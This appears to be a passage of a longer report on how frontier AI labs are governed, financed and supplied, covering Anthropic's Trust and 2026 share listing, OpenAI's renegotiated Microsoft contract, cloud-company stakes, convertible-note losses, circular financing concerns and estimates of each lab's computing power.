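Anthropic's founders and employees can still overrule the Trust if they act together, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus. The employees vote through Class E, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Class E expires at the same time as Class F, after which the Trust should be much harder to challenge. In 2023, OpenAI's staff backed a founder against the board and won, although the directors had the formal power. Anthropic's arrangement gives a similar alliance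 the legal power to win, which might prevent a mass walkout. It also weakens the Trust in the case where it would matter most, a dispute in which the trustees think the founders are wrong and the staff, whose wealth depends on the company, side with the founders.

Outsiders had little chance to study the Trust before the share sale. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on 22 October that the Trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic filed its prospectus four days later. The founders' control may not last, but public investors will not quickly take over if it ends. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a long-used defence against hostile takeovers.

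### Founders with most of the votes

The founders of Meta and Alphabet control their companies, though neither company's charter states a special purpose. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta's shares but has roughly 60 per cent of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes in the same way. SpaceX's share sale in June 2026 left power with Musk alone, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* points out, whereas Anthropic divides it among seven people. Microsoft and Amazon give every share one vote, so shareholders can outvote their chief executives.

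Such structures have become common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of share, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years of trading, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. These returns explain why investors tolerate founder control, but they do not prove that it improves results, because founders of the most promising firms can bargain for extra votes.

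Founder control lets founders pursue their own priorities even when other shareholders disagree. Zuckerberg could spend heavily on AI after Llama 4 disappointed, without having to win over Meta's other shareholders. He could also resist them on child safety, which activists tried for years to raise at the company's annual meetings. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve child safety concerns.

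A lab has little power to bargain for protection after it has been sold. In 2021, Google, which already owned DeepMind, ended talks with the lab about a separate legal structure.

### Whether any structure has changed a decision

The clearest case is OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to keep its nonprofit in control, reversing a plan that it had announced and new investors wanted. The reversal was mainly due to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose consent OpenAI needed because it began as a charity. That origin also led to Musk's lawsuit, and it has constrained OpenAI more than the profit cap did.

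The removal of Altman shows only that OpenAI's board could dismiss its chief executive, since it was unable to make the decision last. The new directors brought him back to the board within four months.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that its safety committee or Trust stopped a release, though private objections could have changed or delayed a model. Under OpenAI's internal rules, an advisory group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough. To stop a release, the Foundation's committee would have to overrule that decision. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring management to leave such decisions to the board.

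Anthropic's best-known sacrifices were decisions by its management. It held back the first Claude in 2022, before the Trust existed, and refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, before Class F existed. Formal powers may have made it easier to refuse the Pentagon, since the founders knew that Amazon and Google could not vote them out for losing government business. Amazon and Google have a different kind of influence because they supply much of the computing power Anthropic needs. Microsoft was in the same position at OpenAI in 2023. It had no voting rights or board seat, but its offer of jobs did more than any shareholder's vote to bring Altman back.

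## Raising money and what investors get in return

A lab can get money from private investors, from cloud companies that also sell it computing power, or from a parent company's profits. Private investors mainly want their shares to gain value. Cloud companies want that too, but they also get a large customer and models to resell. A parent company already owns whatever the lab makes.

### Private investors and the price of a share

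In a funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them. Its valuation is the price per share multiplied by the number of shares, normally including the new ones, so

fraction sold = money raised / valuation

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026), so the new investors got about 14 per cent of the company. Two months later Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, giving up about 7 per cent. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic was valued above OpenAI. Earlier owners' percentage stakes shrink by the fraction sold, so a higher valuation lets a lab raise more while its founders and staff keep a larger share.

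| Date | Firm | Transaction | Money raised | Valuation | Fraction sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Private round | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | 4% |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Private round | Up to $40 billion | $300 billion | 13% |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Private round | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7% |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Staff sell shares to investors | None for OpenAI | $500 billion | None |
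| February 2026 | Anthropic | Private round | $30 billion | $380 billion | 8% |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Private round | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Private round | $65 billion | $965 billion | 7% |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, owner of Grok | Stock market listing | $75 billion | $1.77 trillion | 4% |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Stock market listing | $81 billion | About $1.5 trillion | 5% |

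Investors had little bargaining power in these rounds because there were so many of them. Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, report that Anthropic's round of September 2025 began as a $5 billion sale, grew to $13 billion and had at least 19 investors. Anthropic also suffered no visible harm when one backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX had put about $500 million into the company earlier that year, and its administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

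PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, calculated that the price at which investors bought into Anthropic in May made sense only if the company's revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40 to 50 per cent left after the direct costs of serving customers. That revenue would be seven to ten times its annual rate of $47 billion in May. PitchBook estimated that the company would be worth 70 to 81 per cent less if the margin fell below 35 per cent.

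### Going public

A listing lets early investors and employees sell their shares, and lets buyers who cannot join private rounds invest. SpaceX was the first to list, on 12 June. Its shares rose 19 per cent on their debut and then settled near the offer price, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan*. OpenAI has also filed a confidential draft, but it aims to list in early 2027, according to the same report.

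News reports gave different values for Anthropic at $78 a share, the top of the price range it first proposed for its listing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gave $1.02 trillion, while Boran's *Anthropic’s guide on how to lose $104bn by being worth too much* gave $1.41 trillion. Observer counted only the shares that would exist immediately after the sale, while the higher figure probably includes shares that employees and lenders can still claim. Private valuations normally include those shares too, so the $965 billion private valuation from May should be compared with the higher figure.

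Investors sought about six times the number of shares on offer, and Anthropic set the final price at $83, which raised the wider valuation to about $1.5 trillion. It listed on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares closed up 17 per cent that day, fell below $83 within a week, and by 4 December were about 45 per cent above that price, according to two Fortune reports that month.

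A lab that goes public also loses much of its secrecy. Anthropic had to publish the contracts behind its finances, though it blacked out chip prices, several conversion prices and the revenue targets that some investors had set.

### Microsoft's bargain with OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about $2 billion more by 2022 and $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI agreed to run its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so it paid part of the money back to Microsoft for computing. Microsoft also got a share of OpenAI's revenue and the right to build the models into its own products. OpenAI got a supplier willing to build very large computers for it years before language models drew wide interest from investors.

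Unusually, the agreement did not give Microsoft rights to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached that point. OpenAI intended this limit to keep the most powerful technology out of a commercial partner's hands. Once the licence became valuable, the clause also became a threat to Microsoft. Fortune (2025) reported that the company worried OpenAI might declare AGI early to escape the deal.

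The two companies rewrote their contract in October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, and again in April 2026.

| Term | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's purchases of computing power | Microsoft had the right of first refusal | Any supplier, but OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion more from Azure | Any supplier; Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" |
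| Where customers could get OpenAI's models | API on Azure only | API on Azure, except for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Any cloud; new products normally reach Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence | Excluded AGI | Until 2032, including models after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue | 20% until an expert panel verified AGI | 20% until 2030, up to a cap |
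| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | A share of revenue | None |

The panel lasted six months. In February 2026 both companies said they had not changed the definition of AGI or the process for recognising it. In April Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison, who had followed the AGI clause through successive announcements, concluded that this wording ended it. The payments are now limited by a date and a cap instead of a definition that nobody could apply with confidence.

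Amazon's arrival helps explain the timing. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal with Amazon's cloud service. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. OpenAI then became free to sell through Microsoft's rivals, while Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI and no longer faced the risk of an early declaration of AGI.

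Microsoft did very well from the arrangement. Its stake of about 27 per cent was worth roughly $135 billion in October 2025, ten times what it had invested. It also earned a great deal as a supplier. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, examined OpenAI accounts with revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and found that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more in a single year than it took in from all its customers, and more than Microsoft had invested since 2019. (Microsoft had to pay for the data centres, so this was not all profit.)

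### Amazon and Google as backers of Anthropic

Anthropic took money from two rival cloud companies, so neither could become its only supplier. Amazon invested $4 billion in 2023, $4 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in 2026, and promised up to $20 billion more, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Google invested $2 billion in 2023 and $10 billion later, with up to $30 billion more to follow. Infobae dates the $10 billion to 2024, which is almost certainly wrong, because Anthropic was then worth about $18 billion and Google would have bought more than half of it. The unofficial tracker anthropic-stock.pages.dev dates the investment to April 2026, at a valuation of $350 billion.

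Much of this money took the form of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, often at a price fixed in advance. Amazon's and Google's notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on when they invested. At the listing price of $83, each dollar lent was worth about $40 or $16 in shares.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Amazon's holding after the listing at 14.7 per cent and Google's at 13.7 per cent. At $83 a share, those stakes were worth roughly $158 billion and $149 billion. The shares carry no votes. Amazon would own 23.8 per cent if it converted all its notes, but it chose not to waive a limit on its ownership and kept the remaining notes as debt. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* points out that non-voting stakes have historically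 kept such deals outside formal merger review, though regulators in several countries have examined them.

The contracts also gave the investors ways to steer Anthropic without voting. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets, and that Amazon's later payments depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes. Anthropic has promised to spend about $110 billion on each company's cloud services over the coming years.

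The chip designer Broadcom goes furthest in combining the roles of supplier and lender. It leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. The notes normally carry 9 per cent annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. This saves Anthropic cash while it is growing, but the debt compounds even if the growth stops. If Anthropic covered $1 billion of rent this way, it would owe about $1.09 billion after one year and, if the note ran that long, $1.56 billion after five. The rate rises to 13 per cent for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of its terms.

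*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a US Federal Trade Commission staff report published in January 2025, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that the cloud companies had received large equity and revenue-sharing rights, and some consultation and exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' services. Staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a lab to change suppliers, deprive other start-ups of computing power and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor. The report did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

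Later events support the staff's concern about switching more strongly in OpenAI's case than in Anthropic's. OpenAI needed two rounds of negotiation to get Microsoft's consent to sell its API freely through other clouds, whereas Anthropic already sold Claude through both Amazon and Google.

### What it costs to be the parent

A lab inside Google, Meta or Amazon pays no revenue share and does not need outside investors to value it. The parent's shareholders bear the cost. Amazon reported that its free cash flow, the cash left after investment in property and equipment, fell from $47.7 billion to $14.8 billion in the year to September 2025. It planned about $200 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, and S&P Global (2026) counted $54.2 billion in the second quarter, 68 per cent more than a year earlier. This spending includes warehouses and satellites as well as data centres, and most of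 the data centres serve customers rather than Amazon's own Nova models.

A parent company can keep funding an AI developer only while its other businesses do well and its managers stay interested. SpaceX had less money to draw on when it took over the loss-making xAI, and within four months it was selling shares to the public.

### How Anthropic lost $80.7 billion

Anthropic's prospectus shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 but an operating loss of $693 million. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its sales. A net loss also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of the company's debts. TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026) gives the figures that explain the difference.

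| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Operating costs | −17.0 |
| **Operating loss** | **−0.7** |
| Rise in value of convertible notes and similar agreements | −72.4 |
| Other items outside operations | −7.6 |
| **Net loss** | **−80.7** |

If an investor lent Anthropic $101 million on a note convertible at $5.05 a share, the investor could claim 20 million shares. If the share price rose from $20 in January to $55 in June, the note's value would rise from $400 million to $1.1 billion. Because the note is a liability, accounting rules would require Anthropic to record the $700 million increase as a loss, although no cash had left the company.

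The same effect produced most of Anthropic's $42 billion loss in 2025, when its operating loss was about $8.1 billion. OpenAI had a similar gap, with a net loss of $60.4 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion.

The charge reflects a real cost to Anthropic's other shareholders. When the note converts, the investor pays $5.05 for a share that the public bought for $83, and everyone else owns a smaller part of the company. Anthropic set this cost when it agreed to the conversion price, and its accounts record it only as the share price rises. As Boran expects, the losses have stopped on the notes that have converted, but Amazon still holds notes that convert into about 1.5 billion shares. If Anthropic continues to account for them in the same way, each $1 rise in its share price would add about $1.5 billion to its reported loss.

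The operating figures are a better guide to the business. Anthropic lost about $1.7 billion from operations in the first quarter, made $974 million in the second and lost $567 million in the third, when it bought $5 billion of computing capacity on expensive short-term deals. The cash figures look better. Mint reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, so it had used less than $10 billion net since its founding. However, cash measures can make a company look healthier than it is if it pays some suppliers in notes, because those payments come due later.

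### Whether the money goes in circles

The German newspaper FAZ wrote in its account of the prospectus, *Warum Anthropic 80 Milliarden Dollar Verlust flott wegrechnet*, that Silicon Valley's giants finance one another with dizzying sums. Critics call this circular financing. If a cloud company invests $5 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on that company's cloud services, the company reports $5 billion of sales without any money from outside customers. Strong sales may raise its share price. If the lab then raises money at a higher valuation, the cloud company can also report a gain on its stake. Amazon recorded $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic raised money at a $183 billion valuation. S&P Global warned that another such gain had inflated Amazon's earnings in the second quarter of 2026 and recommended operating income as a cleaner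 measure.

In the late 1990s, telephone equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to their own customers and lost heavily when those customers failed. The Bank of England fears similar problems on a wider scale in AI. In November 2026 it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made stress in one area more likely to spread, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

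Nvidia, which sells chips to the labs and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, rejected the comparison in a note to analysts in November 2025. It argued that its investments were small relative to its revenue, and that the companies it backed raised most of their capital elsewhere and earned most of their revenue from outside customers.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 support that defence. Its customers paid it $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, and it spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure, so it did not need its suppliers' investments to pay their bills. OpenAI's figures do not support the defence, because its payments to Microsoft exceeded its revenue and investors had to cover the difference.

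The investments are also far smaller than the contracts they accompany. Amazon had put about $13 billion into Anthropic by Infobae's count, roughly an eighth of what Anthropic has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud. Most of the promised money must come from customers or other investors. That weakens the claim that the sales are illusory, but it means the suppliers are relying on growth that has not happened yet. Observer puts Anthropic's total purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The cash and investments Anthropic held in June would cover that year's commitments almost twice over, but not those of the years after it. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, Amazon and Google could lose a large customer just as their shares in it fell in value.

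## Securing computing power

Compute is an independent lab's biggest cost. Anthropic's spending on it nearly quadrupled from a year earlier in the first half of 2026 and made up more than half of the company's operating costs, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Labs order most of their compute a year or more in advance, before they know how many customers they will have.

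### What a lab does with its chips

Researchers need compute for experiments, which are mostly small training runs that each test an idea. The lab then combines the ideas that worked in a final training run, which can occupy thousands of closely connected chips for weeks. After the model is released, every user request also uses computing power, and an agent that works for half an hour uses far more than a chatbot giving a short answer.

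Developers usually spend more on experiments than on the final training run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research compute the year before, and that only a minority of it went into the final runs of released models. Anthropic also spends more on research than on serving customers. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of the first-half compute bill, and free access to Claude up to another 7 per cent. At least $5.93 billion went on training, research and staff use of Claude. Anthropic runs all its chips as one shared pool, so chips serving customers are unavailable to its researchers.

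### How outsiders estimate compute

Labs rarely publish how many chips they use, so Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) combines evidence from power use, spending and chip sales. It measures computing power in H100 equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip that labs bought in huge numbers in 2023. A chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two.

OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated which chips filled them and calculated their computing power as about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents. By these figures, the power needed per H100 equivalent fell from about 2 kilowatts to 1.1, because newer chips do more calculation per watt. Applying the 2023 ratio to the 2025 capacity would underestimate OpenAI's compute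 by more than 40 per cent.

Press reports put OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 at $16 billion. At $2 an hour, a plausible rental price, one H100 costs about $17,500 a year, so the bill would pay for an average of about 910,000 H100s. This is consistent with a fleet that grew from 400,000 to 1.7 million during the year.

Epoch AI estimates the world total from chip sales, which had reached about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Some of those chips had not yet been installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six, about 12 million. OpenAI's 1.7 million is 11 per cent of the larger number and 14 per cent of the smaller, so Epoch AI puts the company's share at around 10 to 15 per cent.

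| Firm | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Evidence and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Excludes chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Azure customers, perhaps another 25% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | An OpenAI memo credited it with 1.4 gigawatts, but its cloud bill was only about 40% of OpenAI's |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Mostly the two Colossus sites, whose size is well known |
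| Google | About 4 million running | DeepMind probably had slightly under half |
| Meta | 2.3 million owned, some not yet running | The AI lab shared them with the systems that choose posts and adverts |

If DeepMind had about 2 million and Meta's lab 1 million, the five labs together had roughly 6.5 million of the 16 million running, or 40 per cent. Epoch AI concludes that their share was probably under half, and stresses that these estimates are more tentative than its usual work. Epoch leaves out Microsoft's and Amazon's own labs because it knows too little about them. Smaller developers, firms running open-weight models, and uses such as biology and robotics probably account for much of the remaining computing power.

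The leading developers' share of the world's compute has been rising. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled. Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the world's compute and kept growing at OpenAI's pace while the rest of the industry kept to its own, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production, whose growth has slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity for running agents has grown faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 by another Epoch AI estimate, largely because newer chips suit that work better.

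### Owning the machines: Google, Meta and xAI

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than any other firm. Most of it comes from TPUs (tensor processing units), chips that Google designs for neural networks and has used in its data centres since 2015. Designing its own chips lets Google avoid paying much of Nvidia's profit margin and plan chips and models together. But Google DeepMind, which develops the company's models, shares this compute with Google's other businesses. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose largest customers include Anthropic. Epoch AI could not tell whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI.

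Meta buys most of its chips from Nvidia and builds its own data centres. In July 2025 Zuckerberg announced Prometheus, a one-gigawatt site in Ohio planned for 2026, and Hyperion in Louisiana, designed to grow to five gigawatts. Because construction was too slow, Meta also signed large rental deals with Google, Oracle and the cloud firm CoreWeave from late 2025.

xAI's strength was speed. When Musk learned that a new data centre would take 18 to 24 months, his team looked for an empty building and chose a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI built Colossus there in 122 days in 2024, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, and doubled that number about three months later. The site's grid connection supplied only 8 megawatts at first, far short of the 150 that Colossus needed, so xAI burned natural gas in portable turbines. Aerial pictures from April 2025 showed 35 of them.

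Neighbours complained about the air, and many had learned of the project only from the local news. In April 2026 the civil rights group NAACP and others sued xAI, alleging that it ran a second site, Colossus 2, without the required federal air permits. Reuters counted 59 gas turbines for that site in July. By September Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is about half of OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

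### OpenAI after Azure

Because OpenAI relied on Azure, it did not have to finance data centres, but its computing capacity depended on what Microsoft chose to build. In January 2025, on the day Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, starting in Abilene, Texas. OpenAI expected to share the cost with Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX.

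OpenAI also began renting computing power from CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. In the summer of 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, its first chip for inference, which it is developing with Broadcom, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. OpenAI internally forecast a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, a little slower than before.

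### Anthropic's many suppliers

Anthropic rents almost everything, and from more suppliers than any other leading lab. Tom's Hardware gathered the main contracts from the prospectus.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs | $161.2 billion in rent | Five years from each delivery | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
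| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | Trainium (Amazon's own) and others | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a breach, or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Only after a breach or late delivery |
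| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partly |
| AMD | AMD Instinct | Over $20 billion expected | Starts in 2027 | Only if AMD breaks the contract |
| Google and other TPU suppliers | TPUs | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Deliveries 2028–2031 | Not stated |

Using a variety of chips is difficult because software written for one kind runs badly, or not at all, on another. Anthropic spent years developing a program that decides which work to run on which chips and clouds. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the program helps Anthropic keep costs down and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build rival models, and Anthropic warns investors that they could put their own needs first.

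In 2026 Anthropic began Anthropic Direct, a programme under which partners find the land and power and run the buildings while Anthropic leases the machines. Direct control also means dealing with energy supply and grid costs. According to Observer, the Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had committed $3.4 billion to gas-fired generators. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need, though IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that the company is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing buildings.

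### Renting Colossus from a rival

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power* put at more than 300 megawatts, and then part of Colossus 2. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), gave the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all. Musk said the initial commitment was short "because we might need the compute back", according to Malik (2026) in *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. But Anthropic kept expanding the deal, and its possible total reached $84.5 billion by late September and $120.5 billion by late October.

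Anthropic expected to have all the capacity in December 2026, at a cost of about $3.1 billion a month:

3.1 × 12 = $37.2 billion a year

Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives $2.55 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was therefore

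33.24 + (4.59 − 2.55) = $35.3 billion

At full capacity, SpaceX alone would charge Anthropic more in a year than all of Anthropic's customers had paid in the previous one.

Anthropic's revenue has grown so quickly that the comparison is already out of date. On 31 October its run-rate revenue, which scales recent sales to a full year, was about $81 billion. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscriptions, so one strong month raises the figure a great deal. Four times third-quarter revenue gives a more cautious $68 billion. The SpaceX fee would equal 46 per cent of the first figure or 55 per cent of the second.

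The rental is worthwhile only if the extra chips bring in more than $37 billion a year that Anthropic could not have earned without them, or help it build models that do. Anthropic can leave before 2029, because either side can end the rental with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Its firm obligation from December is therefore around $20 billion at most. Musk could use the same clause to take the capacity back, and Anthropic might struggle to replace it.

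### From $518 billion to $901 billion

News reports in the autumn of 2026 gave very different totals for what Anthropic had promised to spend.

| Date | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | At least $518 billion | Deals with six partners over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable |
| 26 October | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of commitments, plus $125–150 billion for capacity from 2028 |
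| 26 October | $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware's sum of every deal named in the prospectus, cancellable ones included |
| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total for purchase commitments and leases |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same total, updated; payments run until 2045 |

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that the September figure comes from a confidential draft that Reuters saw. The figure has risen since then partly because Anthropic signed more contracts that autumn and partly because the totals count different things. Even the largest total leaves out $150–175 billion of arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, according to Mint.

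OpenAI's commitments total roughly $750 billion, based on announcements and press reports because it has published no prospectus. Most of this is $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon. The Oracle contract is part of Stargate, so adding Stargate's $500 billion to the total would count some money twice. Anthropic has committed about a fifth more than OpenAI on the November figure but much less on the September one. OpenAI's commitments are larger relative to revenue, equal to about 19 years of its reported run-rate revenue of around $40 billion, compared with 11 years for Anthropic.

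### What revenue the contracts need

Anthropic expects to spend $451.6 billion of the total by the end of 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. After the $70.7 billion due in the first year, about $381 billion remains for the three and a quarter years from October 2027, or $117 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had 75 cents of other costs for every dollar it spent on compute. If that ratio held, it would need about $205 billion of revenue a year to break even, two and a half times the October run rate. It would reach that level by the middle of 2028 if revenue grew 5 per cent a month. The run rate rose by 14 per cent in October alone, but Anthropic warns that growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

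Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* likewise concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach the hundreds of billions of dollars. It identifies the main danger as demand for products such as Claude Code, the company's coding agent, nearing saturation. Falling prices are another danger. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The prices in Anthropic's long contracts for computing power do not fall when its own prices do, and most of its customers can leave at any time.

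### How shortage and excess show

When computing power is short, customers face limits on use. In August 2025 Anthropic introduced weekly caps for Claude subscribers, aimed at the heaviest users. A shortage also affects a company's accounts. The expensive short-term deals behind Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 accounted for about half of its $10 billion compute bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, and its adjusted operating margin fell from 19 per cent to 15. Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its supply. It has a reason to tell investors this, because it has $900 billion of commitments, but the prices it was willing to pay support the claim. Epoch AI found that the hourly cost of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and named Anthropic and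 OpenAI as the most likely cause.

A company with too much computing power first has idle machines, as at Colossus, and then looks for tenants. Musk said that his company did not need all its capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*. SpaceX was able to earn income from the surplus because Anthropic was short of computing power at the same time. If the whole industry had too much, every lab would be trying to sublet at once, and those with non-cancellable contracts would still be paying the old prices.

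The revenue a lab earns per dollar of compute is a useful but ambiguous measure, because it can fall when compute is expensive or when data centres sit empty. Anthropic earned 40 cents per dollar in early 2025, when it was paying for capacity ahead of customer demand, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The figure fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter because of expensive short-term compute. Outsiders can tell the two causes apart by watching chip rental prices, which rise in a shortage and fall in a glut.

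## Hiring researchers and keeping them

Chips are of little use to a lab without people who know how to train large models on them. The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026) reports that few engineers worldwide have extensive experience of this work, and that Google used to employ most of them. There are probably a few hundred, though nobody has published a count. The labs' technical workforce is much larger. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks such staff, found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies in August 2026.

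### Know-how that people carry with them

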